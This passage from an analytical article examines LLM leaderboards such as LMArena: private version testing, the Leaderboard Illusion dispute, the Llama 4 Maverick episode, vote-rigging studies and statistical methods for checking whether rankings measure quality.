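Votes cast after the choice reduce the boost, because they had no influence on which version won. If the site pools 3,000 test votes with 3,000 later ones, the boost from testing ten versions falls from 10 points to 5. If it counts only the later votes, the boost disappears.

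A developer can also get extra chances at a high rank by publicly releasing near-copies of a model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that under the usual ranking method, a developer whose model has some chance of winning benefits from submitting another copy, because the copy gives it another chance to win by luck.

### Fit, which more votes confirm

Real versions of a model are not equally good. Suppose their quality varies with a standard deviation of $\tau$ points, and their appeal to voters' weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery, varies independently with a standard deviation of $\omega$. If both follow normal distributions, picking the highest score brings average gains of

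$$\text{quality: } m_K\frac{\tau^2}{D},\qquad \text{fit: } m_K\frac{\omega^2}{D},\qquad \text{luck: } m_K\frac{s^2}{D},\qquad D=\sqrt{\tau^2+\omega^2+s^2}$$

For ten versions with $\tau=10$ and $\omega=15$, the winner's advantage over an average version breaks down like this:

| Votes per version | Gain from quality | Gain from fit | Gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 points | 11 points | 30 points |
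| 3,000 | 8 points | 18 points | 3 points |
| Unlimited | 9 points | 19 points | 0 points |

When each version gets 200 votes, most of the advantage is luck. More votes remove the luck, but they also help the developer find the version that voters like for bad reasons, so the gain from fit grows from 11 points to 19. The gain in quality grows too. If the versions differed only in quality, private testing with plenty of votes would be a good way to find the best one. Votes measure only the sum of quality and fit, so no one can tell from them which of the two varies more.

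Training on votes can go further than picking from ten versions of a model, because the developer can keep pushing the model towards whatever voters reward instead of being limited to what the existing versions do. This risk is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

### How many versions did developers test?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how developers used Arena. It combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this. They had started asking questions after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

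To count private versions, they collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 versions from Meta, all in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. They found another 16 from Meta in Arena's separate vision ranking.

They also point to the rapid changes in first place in November 2024. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini model took the lead a day later. Developing a new model takes longer than a week, so Google was probably testing several versions at once.

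LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the count of 27. It rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for and that large labs submit more because they build more. LMArena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI.

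Singh and colleagues called the practice an "unstated policy". LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple versions, which suggests the old wording left this unclear. A developer who didn't know about the option couldn't use it, so the clarity of the rules affects how fairly the ranking compares companies.

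### How much does private testing gain?

Singh and colleagues simulated versions of a model with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score a developer would find. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in the paper's summary, but about 50 points for 20 in its main text. LMArena objected that the original plot showed the maximum of random draws whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate, 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, is close to the 14 in the table above.

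LMArena is right on this statistical question. For ten versions to yield a 100-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points. Luck alone would produce that much spread only if each version had about 30 votes. It could produce the 50-point gain from 20 versions only if each had about 170 votes, which is still far below Arena's minimum. Gains this large would have to come mostly from versions that voters actually prefer.

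LMArena draws the same conclusion, but calls such versions "substantial model improvements" and adds that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Calling them improvements assumes the ranking is valid, which requires that voters prefer a version because it is more helpful, not because it flatters them.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves, submitting two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each interval extended roughly 20 points either way, and two equal models with such intervals would finish about 12 points apart on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But a developer still benefits from that noise by publishing the higher score.

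They then compared two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better on some benchmarks. On Arena, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, whether or not it was more helpful. A single pair can't show how much candidate versions usually differ.

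### Unequal exposure and retired models

Arena also showed some developers' models much more often than others'. Singh and colleagues measured the largest share of a day's comparisons that any one model from each developer took part in:

| Developer | Highest daily share for one model |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience. Appearing more often narrows the confidence interval around a model's score but doesn't in itself raise the score. Arena's weights correct for how often each pair of models is compared.

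Retired models are a harder problem because the weights can't correct for pairs that the site never shows. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing, though Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and between 87% and 89% of models with downloadable weights.

A simulation showed how retiring a model can alter a ranking. Four models competed on two kinds of task, and each was better at one than the other. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Users gradually moved from the first task to the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the order of all four models, because D had faced its opponents mostly on the task where it was weak.

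The researchers chose these win rates to make the problem visible, so the simulation doesn't show how much retirement distorted Arena's real table. But users' questions did change. The share in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian and left in 2023 would have an outdated score, and new votes between other models would not fix it. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

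### Training on Arena's prompts

Developers whose models appear more often also collect more user prompts, because a company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena sends it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. When Cohere went from one version on the site to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. By LMArena's own statistics, open models had 40.9%. Most of the disagreement is about which models to call "open", since the paper's figures of 29.7% for models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for fully open-source ones add up to 38.6%.

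Old prompts are useful because people often ask the same things again. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from Arena, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. The training was the same except for the share of examples that came from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

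| Training examples from Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 points on the rating scale, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the benefits were specific to Arena and warn of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test without getting better in general.

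LMArena replied that results on a fixed set of 500 prompts, scored by a model judge, don't reliably predict human votes on the live site. This is a fair objection. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a high correlation among ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model trained specifically for such prompts will improve as much in human votes as in the judge's scores.

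Even if human voters had shown the same gain, it wouldn't prove overfitting. A model trained on the questions people ask may have become better at answering them. MMLU can't show whether it has, because picking the right option in a multiple-choice test is very different from explaining something clearly. A stronger test would use new questions from people who don't visit Arena and have experts check the answers. If the gain vanished on that test, the training would have taught the model little beyond how to please Arena's voters.

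### The two Mavericks

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", which put that version in second place. But Meta had not released the experimental version, so people who downloaded Maverick found that it behaved differently from the model on LMArena.

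LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. According to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), a report by the technology news site The Decoder, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

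LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as it expects developers to. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the statement. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that Meta said it had been experimenting. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said the model's quality was uneven elsewhere because some services had not yet set it up properly.

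The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, as telling the *Financial Times* when he left the company that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Luck probably played only a small part in the second-place ranking. If 27 versions were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, choosing the highest-scoring one would add about 13 points, which is unlikely to account for a difference of thirty places. More votes would have confirmed that Arena's voters liked the experimental version. The score was misleading because readers took it as evidence about a different model, the one they could download.

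The evidence that formatting mattered more than substance in this case is weaker than is often claimed. With style control on, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, so differences in length and markup, as Arena measured them then, explain little of the gap between it and the released version in 32nd. The rest may have come from a chattier tone, or from answers that were better for casual conversation. The Decoder also warned against reading much into the released version's rank, since score differences were often small and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above two of Anthropic's popular Claude models.

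### What Arena changed

LMArena announced in its reply that it would mark a model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. The "preliminary" label that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 covers more models. It applies to any model tested anonymously before release and stays until "enough" fresh votes arrive, with no fixed number specified.

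The current policy still lets developers test several versions privately. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each version unless the developer withdraws it sooner. Arena then shares the result with the developer and removes the version from the site. Once testing of a public model begins, however, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

Other rules deal with the Maverick problem. A developer can have a score published at launch for a model available early on Arena only if it confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one the public will get and publicly promises to release it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the table until it can retest it.

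Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena has followed them only in part:

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Publishes scores only for models that the public can use |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Allows several, within the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | Keeps the right to retire models, with no quotas |
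| Show the pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Usually shows public models equally often, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Keeps a public list |

The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), listed increased exposure for new and leading models as an example of these adjustments. The current version no longer includes the example. Both versions guarantee that at least 20% of comparisons involve only public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

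Fresh votes help correct for lucky scores, and written confirmation helps guard against swapped models, but neither prevents a developer from choosing the version that best suits the voters. Publishing the private scores would at least show how many versions a developer tried and how much their scores differed. A developer might reasonably object that this would reveal its plans to competitors, though Arena could publish the number of versions without naming them.

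### Selling evaluations to the companies in the table

When Arena went from a student project to a company, it wrote that it had not fully worked out a business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. It began selling them in September 2025. Customers get a detailed analysis based on the community's votes, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery dates.

LMArena promised that it would evaluate all models by the same method, whether or not their developers pay. It also promised to reserve a sizable part of its comparisons for public and open-source models, to keep important datasets public and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions.

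The company ranks its own customers, so it has a reason to keep the large ones happy, but that doesn't show it has favoured any of them. Visitors cast the votes, and anyone can rerun the published ranking code on the part of the data that Arena releases. Outsiders have less insight into how the company decides which models to retire, how many private versions to accept and when a preliminary score becomes final, all of which can affect a ranking without altering any votes.

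Private testing also benefits users whose tastes resemble those of Arena's voters. Arena argues that companies would test many versions behind closed doors anyway, and that testing them on the site gives the public some influence over which ones are released.

### Dishonest votes

The discussion so far assumes that voters report their real preferences. But someone with a stake in a model could cast false votes, and several studies have estimated how many it would take to change a ranking. The studies added votes to past data, so they did not affect the live rankings.

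In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and found that manipulating under 2% of the votes could move many models up two or three places. Moving a model up 15 places or more took more manipulated votes and worked for fewer models. Models just below a cluster of closely scored rivals were the easiest to move, because gaining a few points put them ahead of several rivals at once. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites an earlier result by Zhao and colleagues, in which a model shifted by up to five places when 10% of the votes were bad.

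Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used a larger collection of 1.7 million votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. In their simulations, hundreds of well-chosen votes, less than 0.1% of the total, could improve a model's rank. A cruder approach needed more than 10,000 votes to move a model up one place. The efficient approaches assume that the cheater can usually tell which models wrote the answers, which may be harder in practice. So few votes are enough partly because many models have similar scores, as in the study where removing two votes changed first place.

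Having many votes gives a ranking some protection against manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed to shift a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of real ones. Arena's text ranking has more than nine million votes, so it should be much harder to shift than Arena's rankings with fewer votes.

A ranking can also shift without any false votes. To raise a favoured model's rank, Fleisig and colleagues added as many as ten copies of another model to the data, choosing one that took more wins from the favoured model's rivals than from the favoured model itself. This typically raised the favoured model by one to seven places, and once by fifteen. People can have a similar effect with honest votes by asking only the kinds of question that their favourite model answers well.

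The usual defences make false votes harder to cast or easier to spot. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) mentions user authentication, limits on how fast people can vote and software that detects malicious patterns. Arena already looks for bots and unusual voting. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest stopping users from viewing many pairs without voting, and giving groups of similar prompts equal weight so that a large number of one kind can't dominate.

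They tried to counter copies by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This cut the largest jump from 15 places to 8, but the average jump rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weighting also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating, so the threat of copies alone isn't a good enough reason for a site to adopt it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest more modest precautions for ranks that depend on very few votes. A site could delay the update, collect more votes on the models concerned or report the result more cautiously.

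## How to check what a ranking measures

Even if every vote is honest, what the votes measure still has to be checked. The first step is to write down a claim that evidence could contradict, such as "When members of the public ask about medicines in English, the higher-ranked of two models makes fewer false statements." Unlike "Model A is better", which is too vague to test, this claim specifies the users, the questions and the quality, and it predicts a result for every pair of models in the table.

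Before seeing any results, the tester should also write down what would count against the claim and what else could explain the ranking. For the medicines claim, the threshold might be a fact-check in which the lower-ranked model does better in four pairs out of ten, and the rival explanation might be that voters like long answers. Almost any result is easy to explain away afterwards. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, a study of how language models advise people on the value of clean water, Alexander and Kling (2026) guarded against this by saving dated predictions for two of their tests before running them.

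### Experts judge the same answers

The most direct check is to show experts the same answers that voters saw, without the models' names or the votes, and compare the two sets of choices. This can reveal errors that voters missed, provided the experts have the time and tools to find them. In the 2024 check by LMSYS, Berkeley graduate students looked up the facts in 160 comparisons for each of two pairs of models:

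| | GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 13B | GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

LMSYS blamed most of the gap between voters and experts on voters' mistakes. That explanation fits the first pair of models better than the second, where expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1.

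The agreement rates are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most comparisons whoever judged them. If there were no ties, and the voters and expert 1 chose independently at random, picking GPT-4-Turbo at the rates in the first column, they would still agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of comparisons, slightly more than the actual 72.8%.

The win rates are more informative. Both experts gave GPT-4-Turbo a higher win rate than the voters did, against both opponents. Converted to the rating scale, its lead over Llama 2 13B was 255 points according to the voters, and 328 and 370 according to the experts. Its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo was 203 points according to the voters, and 269 and 370 according to the experts. By a rough calculation, the largest of the four differences between an expert and the voters is well beyond chance, and the other three are borderline.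 Hasty but unbiased voting would produce this pattern, since random clicks shrink every lead. But GPT-4-Turbo was so far ahead of both opponents that the check had little chance of finding that the voters had ranked the models in the wrong order.

With closely matched models, high agreement can hide a change of order. Suppose experts judge 1,000 comparisons between models A and B and agree with the voters in 800:

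| | Experts choose A | Experts choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Voters choose A | 380 | 150 |
| Voters choose B | 50 | 420 |

The voters choose A 530 times and the experts choose it 430 times, so A leads by 21 points with the voters and trails by 49 with the experts. If the 200 disagreements had split evenly, the experts would also have chosen A 530 times. At 80% agreement, A's win rate with the experts could be anywhere from 33% to 73%, so a report on such a check needs to include how the disagreements split.

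Because both groups judge the same answers, only the disagreements add noise. Let $D$ be the share of comparisons on which they disagree and $d$ the shift in A's win rate. Detecting the shift nine times in ten, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about

$$n\approx 10.5\,\frac{D-d^2}{d^2}$$

comparisons. With 20% disagreement, a shift of 10 percentage points takes about 200 comparisons, and a shift of 5 points takes about 830. At four minutes each, 830 comparisons are 55 hours of work for every expert. A site can't do this for 90,000 pairs of models, but it could do it for the handful at the top whose order readers care about. A reversed order would count against the ranking. So would a shift that favours some models much more than others, even if it reversed none of the pairs tested, because it could reverse others.

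### Correcting many votes with a few trusted ones

A cheaper approach uses a small set of trusted labels to measure the errors in a large set of cheap ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1978 formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

A model judge marks answers as correct or incorrect. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The judge then accepts a share $p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$ of all answers. Solving for $\theta$ and putting in estimates gives

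$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}$$

$\hat q_0$ and $\hat q_1$ come from trusted labels. In one of the paper's examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 60% of a model's answers, the model's corrected accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%.

If the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rates for every model, the correction widens the gaps between models but keeps their order. The order can change when the rates differ. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both A and B, but it accepts 30% of A's incorrect answers, which sound confident, and 10% of B's. If it accepts 60% of all A's answers and 56% of all B's, A appears to be ahead, but the corrected figures are 50% for A and 57.5% for B. Each model therefore needs its own trusted labels, at least where the order matters.

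The formula also works for pairwise votes if "correct" means that experts would choose A. In the table of 1,000 comparisons, voters choose A in 88.4% of the cases where experts choose A and in 26.3% of the cases where experts choose B. If A then wins 53% of another 50,000 votes, its estimated win rate among experts is (0.53 − 0.263) / (0.884 − 0.263), or 43%.

The uncertainty comes from both sets of labels. With $n$ cheap labels and trusted labels for $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers, the variance is approximately

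$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

More judge labels shrink only the first term. For the judge in the example, with 100 trusted labels of each kind, the 95% interval is about ±10.3 percentage points with 1,000 judge labels and ±9.0 with 100,000, and adding more never brings it below ±8.9.

Averaging only the 200 trusted labels would give ±6.9, so here adding the judge's labels makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than trusted labels alone. According to the variance formula, if half the answers are correct and the judge's labels are unlimited, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. Voters who agree with experts 73 to 83% of the time, as LMSYS's did, would probably not meet that threshold.

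Prediction-powered methods, such as the one from Sargent and colleagues, avoid this problem by choosing how much weight to give the judge. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judge's win rate on a large set of comparisons and subtracts the judge's error, estimated on a small set that people also judged. Suppose a judge gives A a win rate of 62% on 50,000 comparisons. On 500 others, the judge gives A 64% and people give it 55%. The judge overstates A's win rate by 9 points on those 500, so the corrected win rate is 53%. For a poor judge, the method scales down both the 62% and the 64%, and with a weight of zero the estimate is the human win rate of 55%.

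Chatzi and colleagues do this for all the models together and build a region that contains all the true win rates with, for example, 95% probability. If the region includes a point where two models have equal win rates, their order is uncertain. For each model, counting how many others are better throughout the region and how many are worse gives a range of possible ranks. In tests with Arena votes and three judges (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4), ranges based only on a judge's votes were often inconsistent with the human ranking.

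Their method treats human preference as the truth. A site that wants to check its voters could use the same method with experts in place of people and voters in place of the judge. If the resulting range excludes a model's published rank, that rank is wrong for the quality the experts judged. However, the trusted sample has to resemble the rest of the data. Lee and colleagues show that existing correction methods can become biased when it doesn't, for instance because it contains too many wrong answers. Their own formula works despite such a difference, but only if the judge's two error rates are the same in the trusted sample and the rest of the data.

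It would be convenient to do without trusted labels altogether. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, come as close as statistics allows. They give each judge $k$ a number $\gamma_k$ for how sharply it distinguishes between models:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ for judge } k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

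A judge with $\gamma_k$ near zero votes almost at random and has little influence on the scores $s$. In simulations with judges of unequal sharpness, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the number of comparisons grew, while the new model's coverage stayed near 95%. But Xu and colleagues point out that $\gamma_k$ doesn't measure objective correctness. If four judges prefer long answers and a fifth checks the facts, the ranking will mainly reflect length, and the fifth judge will appear unreliable.

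### Comparing the ranking with other measures

If scores measure accuracy, they should correlate with other measures of accuracy (the convergent test) and correlate less with things like answer length (the discriminant test). Both tests compare whole rankings, so they require a second measurement for every model but don't require experts to judge individual votes.

Arena ran a large convergent test in July 2026. AI agents with web search checked more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons, and Arena calibrated their verdicts against a set of verified claims. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true. Models with higher preference scores were only slightly more factual, and Arena called the two signals "largely orthogonal". As factuality got more weight, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's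 Grok models rose or stayed level.

This is strong evidence that the ordinary text ranking does not measure factual accuracy, but weaker evidence that voters choose badly. Arena compares the average truth of the claims in two answers, so a cautious answer with two true claims beats a thorough one with nineteen true claims and one false claim. If only one answer makes checkable claims and they are mostly true, the result is a tie. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checking "very pedantic" and says it may not match what is most useful to people.

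Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%. Data cannot show that this weight is right, because it reflects how much Arena thinks readers should care about accuracy compared with preference.

A high correlation can be just as easy to misread. For its AutoEval scores, Arena trained a model on millions of votes to predict which answer people prefer, then used it to rank models released after the training data ended. These ranks correlated above 0.98 with those from live votes. This is good evidence that AutoEval can substitute for voters, but it doesn't show that the voters are right, because a model trained to imitate voters will also imitate their mistakes.

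### Ten models and 795 votes

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran convergent and discriminant tests side by side. Ten AI agents each had six days to turn the same base model, which could only continue text, into an assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the ten assistants without knowing which was which. Benchmark progress in this study is the median distance covered, over 12 benchmarks, from the base model to the assistant that NVIDIA had built from it. The table shows rank correlations with the ratings from 795 votes, before any adjustment for style:

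| Measure | Correlation with human rating |
|---|---|
| WildBench (a model judge rates chat answers) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (a model judge compares chat answers) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median answer length | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.77 |
| Benchmark progress | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

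The ratings pass the convergent test for several benchmarks but fail the discriminant test, because they correlate with answer length about as strongly as with benchmark progress. Adjusting the ratings for style hardly helps, with correlations of 0.72 for both. The two highest correlations are with model judges that rate chat answers, much as the visitors did, and these judges may also favor detailed answers.

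The benchmarks also have faults. GPQA Diamond requires a final line in a fixed format, and one assistant left it out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3. The assistant with the best AIME score came eighth of ten in the visitors' ranking, partly because its long reasoning sometimes left no room for an answer, so the visitors may have been right to mark it down.

The agents then received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's assistant in the style-adjusted ratings, with a median gain of 28 points, but benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 percentage points. The correlation between the two kinds of gain was −0.19. One assistant went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 behind as its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Another gained 98 points without writing longer answers, so Huang and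 colleagues conclude that length does not fully explain the gains.

If votes and benchmarks measured the same ability, these gains should have been positively correlated. The evidence is weak, however, because a correlation across ten models is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.73 to 0.50 for the correlation of −0.19, and 0.19 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.73 between benchmark progress and ratings. Huang and colleagues note that with ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance.

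More votes would help only a little. They would make each rating more precise, but there would still be ten models. If both measures were perfectly precise and had a correlation of 0.7, the interval would depend on the number of models alone:

| Models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

In August 2026, Arena (2026) listed 1,793,983 sessions but only 49 models in its ranking of agents. A correlation between that ranking and another measure would be about as uncertain as in the third row. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several of the 49 models are versions of one another and so aren't independent.

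### Noise and model size

Votes do matter when a correlation is low and the tester needs to know why. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{true}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

A site can estimate the reliability of a vote ranking by splitting the votes into random halves and fitting each half separately. If the two sets of scores correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full set is about $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.67 between halves means a reliability of 0.80. If this ranking has an observed correlation of 0.60 with another measure whose reliability is 0.70, correcting for noise in both raises the correlation to 0.80, so much of the apparent disagreement was noise. If both reliabilities were 0.98, the corrected correlation would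 be only 0.61, which would mean that the two measures do differ.

A high correlation also needs explaining, because almost everything about a language model improves as it gets larger. Suppose preference scores and accuracy have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with model size. Among models of the same size, the expected correlation is

$$\frac{0.7-0.8\times0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)}}=\frac{0.06}{0.36}\approx0.17$$

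The original 0.7 would then be almost useless to someone choosing between two large models. RSI Arena avoids this problem because all ten assistants came from one base model, so size can't explain why some did better.

Latent-factor models are meant to separate such influences across many measures. They represent each benchmark score as a mixture of a few hidden capabilities plus measurement error. Because the main capability often just tracks model size, Kearns lets size influence the capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. On OpenLLM Leaderboard results, this approach fitted better than an ordinary latent-factor model and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method based on how performance grows with size.

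An arena's score could be added to such a statistical model as one more measure. If the score correlated with answer length but only weakly with any capability, that would be evidence against treating it as a measure of ability. But the number of AI models limits this analysis too, because estimating several hidden capabilities requires data from far more than ten.

### Tests that need no right answer

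For many prompts nobody can say which answer is correct, but the votes can still be tested. The simplest test is to plant comparisons with an obvious winner. RSI Arena included pairs where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102 in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Someone who clicks at random passes half the time, so these results suggest that about 4% and 7% of the votes were random. Passing shows that voters glanced at the answers, but not that they checked them.

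Repeat votes by the same person can show whether an even split comes from indifference or from two camps. If two equal camps each choose their own favourite 80% of the time, two randomly chosen voters will agree on the same pair 50% of the time, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But one voter who judges the pair twice will make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% for an indifferent voter. An arena could show a pair again weeks later with the sides swapped, so that few voters would remember what they chose.

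Stated-preference economics has more demanding tests. Economists in this field ask people how much they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. With no market price to compare the answers to, they check whether the answers respond to what should matter. Fewer people should support a project as its cost rises, and people should value a project at least as much as another if it delivers all the same benefits and more.

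Alexander and Kling applied these tests to six language models, using a published survey about water quality. Each model advised an imaginary household on how to vote on nine projects, at ten levels of tax and three levels of income, and answered every question ten times. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. GPT-4o mini still recommended yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued a whole region less than the local area inside it in five of eight comparisons. The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test that Alexander and Kling could score.

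Yet the two newest models, on average, valued the projects at about four and six times as much as the people in the original survey did. Alexander and Kling therefore warn that consistency does not establish accuracy, since a model could pass every test by applying a simple rule of thumb. Failures are more informative than passes. For example, when Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a yes or no, Haiku's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, which contradicts its support for a tax of $3,000.

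The same reasoning can test an arena's voters. A researcher could take a correct answer and make copies with one, two and three false statements, keeping the length and confidence the same. If votes measure accuracy, the correct version should win more often as the number of errors in the copy increases. A win rate that stayed near 50% would be strong evidence that they don't, even on subjects where nobody could rank two real answers. Running the test on each kind of prompt would also show where voters notice errors.

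Economists also ask whether people answer differently when they think the survey will affect a real decision. An arena voter usually has nothing at stake. A site could tell a random half of its voters that the model they choose will handle their next task, and see whether this changes which models win.

### What happens when people use the answers

A company can test whether a higher-ranked model serves people better than a lower-ranked one by randomly assigning tasks to the two models and counting how many each completes. To distinguish success rates of 80% and 75% nine times in ten, it needs about 1,460 tasks for each model. If the higher-ranked model does no better, the company has little reason to pay more for it.

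Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents by picking a model at random for each session. The agents write code, search the web and produce documents for its users. Because the assignment is random, differences in results are due to the model and not to who chose it. A model's score on each outcome is its average minus the average for a baseline mix of models, and the headline figure is the average of its scores on five outcomes. Three depend on users' reactions: whether they mark the task as a success, whether they praise more than they complain, and whether they accept the agent's corrections. The other two come from the session record and measure how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command and whether it tries to use tools that don't exist.

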